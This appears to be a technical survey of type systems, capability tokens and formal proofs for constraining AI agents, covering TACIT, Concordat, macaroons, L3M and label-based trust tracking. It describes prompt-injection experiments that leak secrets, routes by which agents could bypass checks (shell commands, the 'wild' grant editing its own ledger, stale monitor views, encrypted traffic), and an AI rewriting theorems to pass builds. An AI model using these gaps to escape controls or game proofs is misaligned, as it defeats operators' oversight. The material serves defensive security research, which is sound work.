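Safe mode is newer than TACIT. In March 2026, lampepfl's *TACIT* repository page described a validator that searched submitted code for forbidden text patterns, and said a move to the compiler's safe mode was planned. Like the database hook that looked for `DELETE`, a text search is a much weaker check than safe mode. Glama's *TACIT*, a copy of the documentation from October 2026, includes a switch for the compiler's safe mode. One passage lists the switch as on by default and another presents it as optional, so it is safer to set it explicitly. Scala's own documentation calls capture checking "highly experimental and unstable".

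### TACIT's experiments

To test whether secrets leak, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a sample software project with a folder of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials. In another 11 trials, a malicious user either asked for secrets directly or pretended to be someone with a right to them. Each model went through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped in `Classified` and once with them in plain text.

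| Trials in which a secret appeared in the agent's output | Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified | Claude Sonnet 4.6, plain | MiniMax M2.5, classified | MiniMax M2.5, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task with an injection (120) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Malicious user (11) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

The wrapper removed all 13 leaks. Even without it, the agents leaked little in most trials, so the clearest evidence comes from the trials with malicious users, who got secrets from MiniMax M2.5 in 8 of 11 attempts. The test looked for secrets only in the agent's output and would have missed any sent over the network, so the evidence that the wrapper prevents network leaks comes from the type system.

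The agents still completed most ordinary tasks when the secrets were wrapped. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99.2% of the tasks with classified data and 83.3% with plain text, while MiniMax M2.5 completed 90.0% with classified data and 88.3% with plain text. Sonnet's lower score with plain text may come from the setup, since Sonnet often ran out of turns or time, or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

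A second test used AgentDojo, an existing benchmark of prompt injections in banking, office, chat and travel tasks. One of 1,926 attacks on TACIT succeeded. In that attack, a recommendation for a different hotel had been planted in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, and the benchmark counted the attack as a success because the other hotel's name appeared. Much of the text that agents handle in these tasks, including emails, chat messages and reviews, was classified, so the agent's own model never received the instructions planted there.

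TACIT and CaMeL, an earlier defence that tracks data at run time, completed similar shares of AgentDojo tasks in some domains but not all, though Odersky and colleagues describe the shares as comparable. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9% of the office tasks and CaMeL 81.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64.3% of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1.4%.

To find out whether writing typed programs makes agents less capable, they compared the same models with ordinary tool calls and with Scala:

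| Model | Benchmark | Tool calls | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Airline service | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Retail service | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Airline service | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Retail service | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Airline service | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Retail service | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Fixing software issues | 43.3% | 41.7% |

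The last difference is 5 of 300 issues. In the service tasks, at most 7.93% of the programs needed a second attempt after a compile error.

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later system from the same group, had less success. It lets a model fill gaps in a running Scala program. The compiler checks each piece of code against the variables and capabilities available at that point, and the code can contain gaps for further agents to fill. DeepSeek's v4-flash model solved 76.0% of customer-service tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues call these results "on par", but the gap of 14 percentage points is substantial. The compiler rejected 22.4% of the code the model wrote for retail tasks. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models see less Scala than Python in training, so newer models may have less trouble.

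### What the compiler cannot settle

The type `FileSystem^` is the same whether it covers `/work` or the whole disk. TACIT checks paths at run time and raises an error if one lies outside the root folder that the code requested. But the agent writes the request, so it chooses the root. An operator has to set an outer limit, which by October 2026 defaulted to the server's working folder. The documentation describes no such default for the network. If the operator doesn't list permitted hosts, agent code can name any host in its request. The compiler then guarantees only that the code requests network access before using it.

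The protection of classified data also depends on configuration. TACIT classifies files by matching their paths against patterns, such as `.ssh` and `.env`, so a password in a file whose path matches no pattern is read as plain text. Newer versions can post classified data to a permitted host. If that host publishes what it receives, as a code-hosting site may, a hostile agent could make the secret public without causing a type error.

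The wrapper also protects only confidentiality. Any text can become classified, and by default agents may write classified text to classified files. According to Glama's copy of the documentation, an agent could therefore overwrite `.ssh/authorized_keys`, the file that determines who may log in to a machine. A separate setting blocks such writes.

The type system cannot check what shell commands do, because the compiler does not see the programs they launch. TACIT can restrict an agent to a list of commands, but its sample configuration permits `java` and `make`. An agent that can write a program or build file and run it with one of these commands can do anything the operating system allows. Odersky and colleagues recommend a sandbox as a second layer. The operator must also disable the agent's built-in file and shell tools, or the agent can bypass TACIT.

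The compiler also trusts library modules that a developer marks with `@assumeSafe`, which makes them available to agents without the safe-mode checks. Scala's documentation gives the example of a mail function that asks for the user's approval before sending. If the developer left out the approval step, agent code that called the function would still compile. TACIT's shared library is about 1,000 lines long, so a careful review is feasible.

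Finally, well-typed code can still do harm with the authority it has. For example, an agent with write access to a project can delete it. In LACUNA's version of AgentDojo, 8 of 1,898 injections succeeded. Zhao and colleagues point out that their system does not stop an attacker from misusing a capability that the task legitimately needs. LACUNA also lets a nested agent use any capability in scope, so the developer has to narrow the scope to give that agent fewer. Odersky and colleagues left a full test with several agents to future work.

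### Typestate and single-use approvals

Capture sets describe which resources code may use, but not in what order. An approval has to come before the action it permits, and it should permit that action only once. *Mechanisms for compile-time enforcement of security* (Strom, 1983) introduced a way to check such rules in a language for secure systems at IBM, and *Typestate* (Strom and Yemini, 1986) developed it into a general concept. An object's type determines which operations code may ever perform on it, while its typestate determines which of those are allowed at a particular point in the program. For example, a file's type may include a read operation, but its typestate disallows reading after the program has closed the file.

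In Rust, a programming language with strict rules about who owns a value, a developer can imitate typestate by giving each state its own type:

```rust
mod gate {
    pub struct Requested { command: String }
    pub struct Approved  { command: String }
    pub struct Executed  { output: String }

    impl Requested {
        pub fn new(command: String) -> Self { Requested { command } }

        pub fn ask_user(self) -> Result<Approved, String> {
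            if prompt(&self.command) {
                Ok(Approved { command: self.command })
            } else {
                Err("denied".to_string())
            }
        }
    }

    impl Approved {
        pub fn execute(self) -> Executed {
            Executed { output: run(&self.command) }
        }
    }

    // `prompt` and `run` are private functions in this module.
}
```

When the model outputs a command to run, the runtime creates a `Requested` value. That type has no `execute` method, so code that calls `execute` before approval does not compile. Code outside the module cannot construct an `Approved` value directly, because its field is private, and can get one only through `ask_user`. The `Approved` value also contains the command, so outside code cannot show the user one command and then run another.

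An approval works only once:

```rust
let request  = Requested::new("git push origin main".to_string());
let approved = request.ask_user()?;
let done     = approved.execute();
let again    = approved.execute();   // rejected: `approved` has moved
```

The `execute` method takes `self`, so calling it transfers ownership of the approval to the method. The variable `approved` can't be used after that, and the compiler reports an error on the last line.

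This wouldn't work in a language where code can freely copy values or references. The program could make a copy before the first push and use it for a second one. Similarly, if two references point to one object and the program executes the action through one of them, the compiler may still treat the other as approved. Strom's language avoided this by taking pointers out of the programmer's direct control. Rust moves values by default, so assigning `approved` to a second variable makes the first unusable.

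Ideally, the program would have to use each approval exactly once. Rust's ownership rules guarantee only at most one use, so a program may discard an approval without running the command. That is harmless for an approval, but it matters more when a program reserves part of a budget and must later either spend it or give it back. A developer can also undo the guarantee by adding `#[derive(Clone)]` to the `Approved` type, which creates a method for copying the value, and code marked `unsafe` can duplicate it too.

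Ownership rules also apply only within a single process. If a runtime saves an approval to disk and loads it twice after a crash, it has two valid approvals. To prevent this, it needs a database record that it can atomically mark as used. The value also keeps the type `Approved` even if the user later revokes the permission. The `execute` method can recheck the current permissions, but the compiler won't detect a missing check.

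The module does not provide complete mediation either, because any other Rust code in the runtime can start a process through the standard library without using `gate`. Scala's safe mode blocks such calls in the code it checks, but a Rust team would need a separate rule that forbids them outside the module.

### Typestate in agent frameworks

Little published evidence shows that agent frameworks use typestate at compile time. The closest examples enforce the same idea while the agent runs. Sikaroudi (2026) explains in *Concordat* that a language model is not a program a compiler can check. His Python library offers the model only the tools that are legal in the current state. For example, a refund agent can at first only verify the customer's identity, then only propose a refund, and then only request a decision that a person must make.

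When a developer defines an agent, Concordat checks that every state is reachable and leads to some final outcome. It also checks that a class extending another agent class doesn't add a shortcut, such as an instant refund that skips approval.

Sikaroudi tested a simple version with two states on 50 airline-service tasks. The agent could change a booking only after the customer's latest message contained "yes" or a close variant. Simulated customers pressed the agent to act without confirmation:

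| Model | Agent | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |
| gpt-4.1 | Standard | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

Sikaroudi points out that the zeros are guaranteed, because the test and the library use the same definition of "yes". The standard agent's results are more informative. In the first set of Haiku runs, the agent broke the rule in 13 tasks, and the benchmark gave full marks to 8 of them because the booking ended up as the customer wanted.

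These approvals are also looser than those in the Rust version. After one "yes", the agent stays in the confirmed state until the customer's next message, so it could make several changes on a single confirmation. The word test would also accept a reply such as "yes, but not that one".

Concordat also divides budgets when one agent hands work to another. Version 0.0.3 broke attenuation by accepting negative amounts, so a parent with 100 units could give a child −50 and end up with 150. A type for non-negative numbers would have ruled this out, but version 0.0.4 added a run-time check instead.

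*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which also works at run time. It checks each proposed tool call against the calls made so far, for example to require authentication first. TJC-LP's Scala library *Scalagent* records in an agent's type that it has only read-only tools and a budget, but not the stages of an approval. Liu's *λ_A* (2026) defines a typed language for combining agents and proves that its bounded loops terminate. A checker based on this language found 94.1% of 835 real agent configurations to be incomplete, but only 54% of its warnings were correct when it read the configuration files without the code.

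### Tokens for processes that share no compiler

A compiler cannot check a child agent that runs on another company's server. The parent can instead send a token that limits what the child may ask of a service, and the service checks the token with each request. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) presents a token that any holder can restrict further without contacting the service that issued it.

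The construction uses a keyed hash, HMAC(k, m), which turns a secret key k and a message m into a short signature. Nobody can feasibly produce the signature without the key, or work out the key from the signature. Suppose that a file service has a secret key k₀ and issues a token to a parent agent. The parent adds two restrictions, which the design calls caveats:

```
s0 = HMAC(k0, "token 57")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "operation = read")
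s2 = HMAC(s1, "path begins /work/docs/")
```

The parent sends the child the three pieces of text and s2, but keeps s0 and s1. The child can add another caveat by using s2 as the next key. It cannot remove the path restriction, because it would need s1, which it cannot compute from s2. When the child makes a request, the service recalculates the chain from k₀, compares the final signature with the one the child sent, and checks that every caveat holds.

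A child's authority is therefore its parent's authority limited by extra conditions, so child ≤ parent holds without anyone having to compare the two policies. Even a strange or hostile caveat can only narrow the token. If a child with a read-only token adds "operation = write", no request can satisfy both conditions, so the token becomes useless.

This argument requires the service to apply all the caveats together. If it let a later expiry time replace an earlier one, a child could extend its own access. In slides on using macaroons with the web authorisation standard OAuth, Madden (2024) avoids this by using the earliest expiry time. He also warns that macaroons have no official standard. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) formally defines their security and studies several constructions.

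Hegelich and colleagues use similar tokens for delegation in ActiveSecHarness, a security layer for coding agents. On held-out cases, its deterministic checks blocked 93.9% of attacks and none of 120 harmless calls. These figures cover all the checks together, so they are weak evidence about the tokens themselves. *L3M* also passes tokens between agents.

Several of the requirements for delegation need more than a macaroon:

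| Requirement | Why the token is not enough |
|---|---|
| An approval that works once | Copies of a token are identical, so the service must record which ones it has accepted |
| A budget shared by two children | Each token is valid on its own, so the service must keep a running total |
| Immediate revocation | A token stays valid until it expires or the service blocks it |
| A permission that the parent lacks | Caveats only narrow, so the service must issue a new token |
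| No leaks between children | Caveats limit requests to the service, not what children tell each other |

Blocking token 57 at the service stops the parent and every descendant at once, because all their tokens start from the same identifier. Removing only one of the parent's permissions is harder, because the parent may keep its old token even if the service sends it a narrower one.

Macaroons are also bearer tokens, so anyone who obtains a copy of one can use it. A prompt injection that causes a child to print its token gives the attacker the child's authority over the service, unless a caveat ties the token to something the attacker doesn't have. The runtime can reduce this risk by keeping tokens out of the model's conversation and attaching them to requests itself.

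## Proving that delegation never adds authority

Nobody can remove a macaroon's caveats, so the token can only become narrower. Approvals, revocations and new agents also change a runtime's permission tables. Model checking covers these changes for a fixed number of agents and permissions, while a proof can cover any number because it works one step at a time instead of listing states.

### Proof by induction

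An invariant is inductive if it holds at the start and every possible step from a state that satisfies it leads to a state that also satisfies it. It then holds after one step, after two, and so on through any run.

Many true invariants fail this test. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the grandchild in the three-agent chain never has more authority than the root, or P₃ ⊆ P₁. This step breaks the proof:

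| State | P₁ | P₂ | P₃ | P₃ ⊆ P₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | read | read, net | none | True |
| After agent 2 starts agent 3 with net | read | read, net | net | **False** |

The runtime's check allows the step because agent 2 has net. No real run reaches the "before" state, in which agent 2 has a permission that its parent lacks. But an inductive proof can assume only the statement being proved, and P₃ ⊆ P₁ doesn't restrict agent 2's permissions, so the proof can't rule that state out.

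Adding P₂ ⊆ P₁ to the statement repairs the proof, because the "before" state no longer satisfies it. With cascading revocation, every step now preserves both conditions:

- When agent 1 starts agent 2, the runtime checks that the new set is within P₁.
- When agent 2 starts agent 3, the runtime checks that the new set is within P₂, which is itself within P₁.
- A revocation removes the same permission from all three sets.
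- Reading untrusted content changes no permissions.
- The end of a turn empties P₂ and P₃.

In Lean, the language AWS used for its proofs about Cedar, the step that starts agent 3 looks like this:

```lean
theorem start_agent3 {Perm : Type} {P1 P2 S : Set Perm}
    (child_ok : P2 ⊆ P1)   -- the added condition
    (check : S ⊆ P2) :     -- the runtime's test of the request
    S ⊆ P1 :=
  fun _ h => child_ok (check h)
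```

Without `child_ok`, Lean rejects the proof. `Perm` can be any type, so the theorem also covers permissions for infinitely many file paths. For longer chains, the statement becomes "every agent's permissions are within the root's". The same reasoning applies, so the proof also covers chains too long for a model checker to search.

The parent-child version, P₃ ⊆ P₂ ⊆ P₁, needs the further condition that agents that aren't running have no permissions. Without it, the table could list read for all three agents while only agent 1 is running. If agent 1 then started agent 2 with no permissions, agent 3's entry would be larger than that of its parent, agent 2. Real code needs this condition too if it reuses the records of finished agents.

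A failed proof step can also expose a real bug, such as a revocation that reaches only agent 1. Adding a condition won't help in that case, because the runtime can actually reach the bad state.

### L3M's grants, tokens and budgets

Amazon's *L3M*, from September 2026, is an agent runtime written in Lean 4, with theorems about its own permission checks. Because the theorems are also written in Lean, the runtime does not build if a change breaks one of them.

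An append-only ledger records every agent, its parent and its grants. A grant is a record with one field for each kind of authority, and a function called `restrict` computes the meet of two grants field by field. A Lean theorem states that the result never exceeds the parent's grant. Here is a simplified example:

| Field | Parent's grant | Requested for the child | Meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting children | Yes, including lasting ones | Only for the duration of a call | Only for the duration of a call |
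| Sandboxed shell | No | Yes | No |
| Web hosts | `api.github.com`, `pypi.org` | `pypi.org`, `example.org` | `pypi.org` |

The runtime refuses this request instead of reducing it, because the child asks for a shell and a host that its parent lacks. A request is within the parent's grant exactly when it equals its meet with that grant, so the meet describes every grant a child can receive when it starts.

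The grant then determines what the child can do. When an agent starts, the runtime creates a token for each kind of authority in the grant. Every operation on files, processes, Git or the network takes a token as an argument, and the token carries its own limits, such as a list of hosts. The model sees only the tools that its tokens cover. Lean theorems establish that the runtime creates no token without a matching grant, and that a narrower grant never produces a token that a wider one would not.

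A budget counts model calls. When a parent lends calls to a group of children, *L3M* proves that

sum of the children's limits + calls the parent still has available ≤ the parent's limit

For example, a parent with a limit of 100 calls that has used 10 can lend 50 and 30 and keep 10. The theorem covers a single batch of loans. When a child finishes, its unused calls return to the parent, which may lend again. If a bug also returned calls that the child had already used, every batch could satisfy the inequality while the agents together made far more than 100 calls. Bounding the whole run requires another invariant that covers later loans and returns, and Amazon's researchers have not proved one.

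### A bound on every descendant

The most important theorem for delegation limits an agent at any depth by the root of its tree. The obvious version is

grant(descendant) ≤ grant(root)

This is false even for a direct child. The root agent `alice/main` may write to the Git branches under its own name. This right comes from its name, so its stored grant doesn't list those branches. When it starts `alice/main/worker`, it may let the child use them, and the child's stored grant does list them. The child's stored grant then contains branches that the root's doesn't, although the child can do nothing with them that its parent couldn't.

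The corrected theorem adds what the stored grants leave out:

grant(descendant) ≤ grant(root) + the own branches and mail permissions of every ancestor

The rule holds for every ledger that agents can produce, whatever the size of the tree. *L3M* also keeps a simpler, false version of the rule in its code, with a proof that it is false, so that later developers don't assume it is true.

The theorem doesn't limit a descendant by every ancestor. Grants can change after an agent starts, and the runtime compares a new grant with that of the agent issuing it, which may be a grandparent:

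| Event | Root | Middle agent | Worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three are running | read, net | read | read |
| The root gives the worker net | read, net | read | read, net |

The theorem still holds because the worker is within the root's grant, but the worker now has more authority than its parent. *L3M* therefore guarantees the parent-child invariant only when a child starts. This matters because the middle agent may assign the worker's tasks. If the middle agent reads a hostile page, its instructions can cause the worker to use net.

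The theorem also doesn't cover changes made by a human. A person can edit a grant file and commit it, and no agent's grant limits what the person may add. The theorem excludes any ledger with such a regrant, even if the person only removed a permission, so it doesn't cover the revocation that caused the first counterexample under model checking. Retiring an agent along with its descendants is a less selective way to revoke permissions.

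### What L3M trusts

The guarantees rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Guarantee | Basis |
|---|---|
| A child's grant is within its parent's at the start | Lean proof |
| A file path cannot climb out of the agent's folders | Lean proof about the path's text; a check at run time for symbolic links |
| Nobody can forge a token | A check that runs in every build |
| A tool that an agent writes for itself adds no authority | Lean proofs for individual checks; argument and tests for the whole |
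| The container software follows the plan it receives | A stated assumption |

The trusted base includes Lean's kernel and compiler, six small C files that make system calls, the Linux kernel, and ordinary programs such as git. It also includes the model provider's API and the person who writes the root grant. The runtime doesn't prevent that person from giving one agent both private source code and access to any host.

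Amazon's researchers state that "there is no session-wide safety theorem." Each theorem concerns one check. They argue that the checks work together, but they don't prove it. They also haven't proved that malicious Lean code cannot affect the machine while the runtime is loading it. A grant called `wild` gives an agent a shell without a sandbox. One command in that shell could change the agent's own grant or the ledger, and only the review before the command runs could prevent this.

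### What the limits cost on Terminal-Bench

Amazon's researchers measured how much work agents can do under these limits, using 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. All the agents used Claude Opus 5 and had three attempts at each task. Tools are "tame" if the runtime can undo their effects or if a token limits those effects in advance, so they need no review.

| Setup | Tasks solved in at least one of three attempts | Model calls per successful attempt |
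|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, no permission checks | 59.5% | 53.0 |
| *L3M* with a shell, no review | 41.7% | 53.2 |
| Shell, with review; disputed commands run | 40.5% | 100.9 |
| Shell, with review; disputed commands don't run | 43.2% | 107.3 |
| Tame tools only | 27.0% | 53.3 |
| Tame tools, without tools the agent writes | 24.3% | 41.5 |

Amazon's researchers conclude that tame tools achieve about two thirds of what the shell does, which is true if we count tasks solved at least once. If we count individual attempts, the share is 18 of 34, or about half. Tools that agents write for themselves add one solved task.

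Review nearly doubled the number of model calls without a clear effect on success. About 90% of the shell commands were ultimately judged safe. In 2.4% of reviews, the two models failed to agree, and a human would decide those cases.

The gap between Claude Code and *L3M* with a shell is harder to interpret, because nobody has tuned the newer runtime's prompts and tools. The fall from 41.7% to 27.0% is a clearer measure of how much the limits reduce performance, because the harness is the same. None of these results tests the theorems, and solving a Terminal-Bench task doesn't require a tree of agents.

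### The non-amplification theorem

Zhang and Zhang (July 2026) prove that in any runtime that meets a list of assumptions, no effect can fall outside all the ceilings that users have set, however much the agent's memory, tools or children change. In the short version of the theorem, they assume that all delegated authority is below some ceiling. They derive this in a longer version in the appendix.

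The longer proof first follows any grant back to a user. A child's grant is within its parent's, the parent's is within the grandparent's, and after finitely many steps the chain ends at a ceiling. The proof then uses induction on the number of actions the monitor has admitted. With no actions there are no effects. For each further action:

1. Complete mediation means that the new effects come only from the admitted action.
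2. Monitor integrity means that the decision came from the real monitor, using the real list of grants.
3. Sound admission means that everything the monitor believes the agent could do under the grant is within the grant.
4. An accurate view means that the monitor's belief covers everything the agent could really do.
5. Attenuating delegation puts the grant below a user's ceiling.

The proof also requires each action to be justified by a single grant. Otherwise an agent could justify an upload by combining permission to read a file under one grant with permission to use the network under another.

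To show that the fourth step is necessary, Zhang and Zhang describe an agent that may edit code and run tests but has no network access. The harness reloads its configuration and adds a network service without notifying the monitor. The agent then runs the tests and sends their output to that service. The request refers only to local tests, so the monitor applies its rule correctly but to outdated information. The agent can repeat this any number of times. A monitor for Claude Code would likewise have to track edits to a child agent's definition file.

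Zhang and Zhang don't test their assumptions on a runtime, but the documentation of *L3M* is detailed enough to try:

| Assumption | Does *L3M* satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Complete mediation | Without `wild`, probably. A build check stops most code from reaching the operating system directly, but no theorem covers the whole program. |
| Monitor integrity | Without `wild`, agents cannot write grants or the ledger. With it, only review protects them. |
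| Sound admission | Partly proved. Lean theorems cover important checks, including those on grants and path text. |
| Accurate view | Partly. A tool's type lists its effects, and tools that agents write load only at the next start. The runtime cannot see what a remote service does with a request. |
| Attenuating delegation | At the start of a child, if the parent's own branches count as part of its authority. A later grant may exceed the parent's. |

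The exceptions to attenuation are less serious here than they were for the parent-child invariant. If a grandparent gives a worker the net permission, the chain back to the user goes through the grandparent and still ends at the root's ceiling. If a person gives the permission, that grant becomes another ceiling. The theorem still holds, although the agents can now do more.

`wild` is a much bigger problem because it breaks two assumptions. An operator who wants the theorem's guarantee has to withhold `wild` from every agent. The accurate-view assumption is probably the hardest to establish for any runtime with remote tools. For example, a permitted push that contains a GitHub workflow file has effects beyond the repository.

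### A proof about a model and a proof about code

Lean can fully check a proof that has no connection to a working program. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) covers agents that look for security flaws in websites, and proves that a monitor keeps such an agent within a contract. In the paper's example, a client allows up to 10,000 GET and HEAD requests in total to subdomains of `example.com`, with reports sent only to the operator's dashboard. The agent may not touch local files or start programs.

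For each proposed event, the monitor checks the target, the allowed and forbidden kinds of effect, the budget, and where any data would go. If a page within the scope redirects the agent to `admin.example-corp.com`, the request for the original page is legitimate, but the monitor denies the redirected request because its target is outside the contract.

The proof is another induction, over the list of events the agent proposes. An empty record satisfies the contract. If the monitor denies an event, the record stays the same, and if it allows one, the new event has just passed all the checks. The proof assumes nothing about the agent, so it holds even if an attacker controls the agent.

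David and colleagues developed the model, not an enforcement program. To apply the theorem, an engineer has to show three things about a real system:

- Every real effect produces a correct event.
- Every event reaches the monitor first, and a denied event cannot happen.
- Each event declares all the data flows that the contract is meant to control.

They call these "deployment obligations, not mechanized lemmas". A system can fail to meet them when web traffic is encrypted. A monitor in the operating system's kernel can detect a connection to `api.example.com`, but encryption hides whether the request is a GET or a POST. If the code that creates events recorded every such connection as a GET, the agent could send forbidden POST requests. The theorem would still be true, because the monitor in the model would have received only GET events. To enforce this contract, the monitor has to inspect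 each request before encryption, for instance inside the tool that sends it.

The closest the model comes to delegation is a theorem about narrower contracts. A contract refines another if it has a narrower scope, fewer allowed effects, no larger budgets, and so on. Anything an agent does within the narrower contract is then also within the wider one, provided both contracts count usage in the same way. Otherwise a child agent could have a budget of 5,000 requests but count every hundred requests as one. The theorem applies to one record of events at a time, so it doesn't rule out two child agents with separate counters making 10,000 requests each.

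For systems that start new agents, David and colleagues prove only a conditional result. If every change keeps the system "safe" and every run of a safe system satisfies the contract, then the contract still holds after any number of changes. For a real runtime, most of the work would be proving those two conditions. In the one deployment they model concretely, "safe" just means the monitor is switched on.

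*L3M* closes part of this gap because its theorem about comparing grants applies to the same Lean function that the runtime calls. A developer therefore cannot change the function and keep a proof that only holds for the old version. Agenra's enforcement program and LLMbda's verified interpreter (discussed with trust labels) also run Lean code directly. But *L3M*'s theorems about the order of events apply to a model of the event loop, and the code that interacts with the operating system is trusted without proof.

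| Work | What the proof is about | Who checked the proof | What an engineer must still show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Zhang | Any runtime that meets the assumptions | Human readers | That the runtime meets all of them |
| David and colleagues | A model of a monitor | Lean | That real effects match the model's events and reach the monitor |
| *L3M* | Individual checks in a working runtime | Lean | That the checks combine and the trusted code is correct |

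### The cost of a proof

For decades, the main argument against proofs about code was the work they required. The standard example is seL4, a small operating system kernel. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) puts the verification at 20 person-years. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, gives about 25 person-years for the whole project, including design and implementation. Its members wrote 200,000 lines of proof by hand for 7,500 lines of C, about 27 per line of code. They did not verify the assembly code or the 1,200 lines that start the system.

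The proofs about the seL4 microkernel go much further than any proof about an agent runtime so far. The original proof showed that the kernel's C code does what its specification requires. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes later proofs that the compiled program matches the C code and that the kernel enforces access control correctly.

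In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 programs that existing projects use for fuzzing, or testing with many random inputs. Each proof shows that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The proofs assume models of a RISC-V processor and Linux.

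Most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. A week later, Leip (2026) reported in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* a proof that covers the complete behaviour of one x86 program running as a Linux process. Zellic and V12 combined AI models with guidance from human experts. A proof about the compiled program does not rely on the compiler, which is one of the larger parts of *L3M*'s trusted base.

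The work on the 123 libraries differed from seL4 in more than cost. It needed almost no specification work, because "doesn't crash" means the same thing for every library and the fuzzing projects had already chosen what to run. The seL4 team had to describe what a kernel should do before they could prove that theirs does it. A permission invariant is somewhere in between. Its formula is short, but someone has to choose between versions of it, for instance by deciding whether a grandparent may bypass the parent.

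AI models have also started to formalise agent runtimes. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an experiment in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the Claude Agent SDK in Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus consider the bugs real and the method very effective, but they argue that it doesn't yet show whether the code is correct. They think that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to choosing the right specification, model and assumptions.

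Their company sells verification, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the theorems about delegation support it. Lean exposed the problem with the simple root bound in *L3M* because the statement was false. It would have accepted a proof of a statement that was true but too weak, such as the at-start version of the parent-child rule. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but points out that people mean many different things when they call a system "formally verified".

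People also can't find such a mistake by reading the proof. Keles reports that Claude wrote a billion lines for the 123 libraries, an average of about four million for each of the 239 programs. A reviewer can rely on the proof checker to check those lines, but still has to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses.

An AI model that writes both the code and the proof can also get a successful build by changing what it has to prove. In *L3M*, a change that breaks a theorem fails to build unless it also rewrites that theorem. Amazon's researchers therefore recommend keeping the specification under a separate grant that the agent improving the code does not hold, and checking every new version, including any assumptions its proofs have added, against that specification.

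## Checking that trust only falls within a turn

An agent's grants stay the same when it reads a hostile web page, so a proof about grants cannot show whether the agent should still use them. The second invariant requires the runtime to record where each piece of content came from and to combine these records correctly as the agent reads more.

### Combining labels

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, present a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label. In their examples, a label is a set that may contain the marks U, for untrusted, and S, for secret. (TACIT's `Classified` wrapper has the same purpose as S.) When a program computes a value from several others, the result gets the union of their labels, an operation with the name *join*:

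- {} ∪ {} = {}
- {} ∪ {U} = {U}
- {U} ∪ {S} = {U, S}

One untrusted input therefore makes the result untrusted, even if every other input is trusted. The trust bit from the earlier sections is 1 if a conversation's label lacks U and 0 otherwise, so the trust bit of two joined labels is the smaller of their bits.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to upgrade a library, and the agent reads four things during the turn:

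| Step | Content | Content's bit | Conversation's bit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's request | 1 | min(1, 1) = 1 |
| 2 | The project's build file | 1 | min(1, 1) = 1 |
| 3 | Release notes on a website | 0 | min(1, 0) = **0** |
| 4 | The company's deployment guide | 1 | min(0, 1) = **0** |

If the conversation's trust bit is t and the new content's bit is v, the conversation's updated bit is min(t, v). This is never more than t, so trust cannot rise. If v is 0, the updated bit is 0, as the companion rule requires. By induction, the bit stays at 0 after the agent first reads untrusted content.

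A runtime that stored only the label of the latest content would go back to 1 at step 4. A test that ended with the untrusted website would miss this bug, so a good test has to read trusted content afterwards.

The proof also assumes that the bit falls by the time the content arrives. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares three positions for a command that removes an agent's send tool. If the command runs after the agent has read an email and a secret, an injection in the email can send the secret first. If it runs between the email and the secret, the injection can still send private data that the agent held from the start. The command prevents both leaks only if it runs before the agent reads the email.

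When several agents work in parallel, the order is harder to guarantee. In Cloudflare's design, which Silverlock calls the Trust Ratchet, the harness holds back a sensitive response until every component that enforces permissions has confirmed the new restrictions.

### Where an implementation can raise trust again

The two-line proof covers only changes that go through the minimum. In a real runtime, other code also sets labels, often in parts that have nothing to do with reading web pages:

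| Event | Possible mistake | Property to check |
|---|---|---|
| A new turn begins | The runtime sets the bit to 1 but keeps the old conversation | If the bit is 1, the conversation contains no untrusted content |
| The runtime reloads a saved conversation | It restores the text without the labels | Saving and reloading leave every label unchanged |
| A summary replaces old messages | The summary counts as the agent's own text | The summary's label includes the labels of everything its writer read |
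| An agent reads a memory or file that an agent wrote earlier | The file counts as trusted because it is local | The label on reading includes the label at the time of writing |
| A child reports to its parent | The report counts as a trusted tool result | The parent's new label includes the child's |
| A person approves something | The runtime marks the whole conversation as trusted | Only the exact value or call that the person saw changes status |

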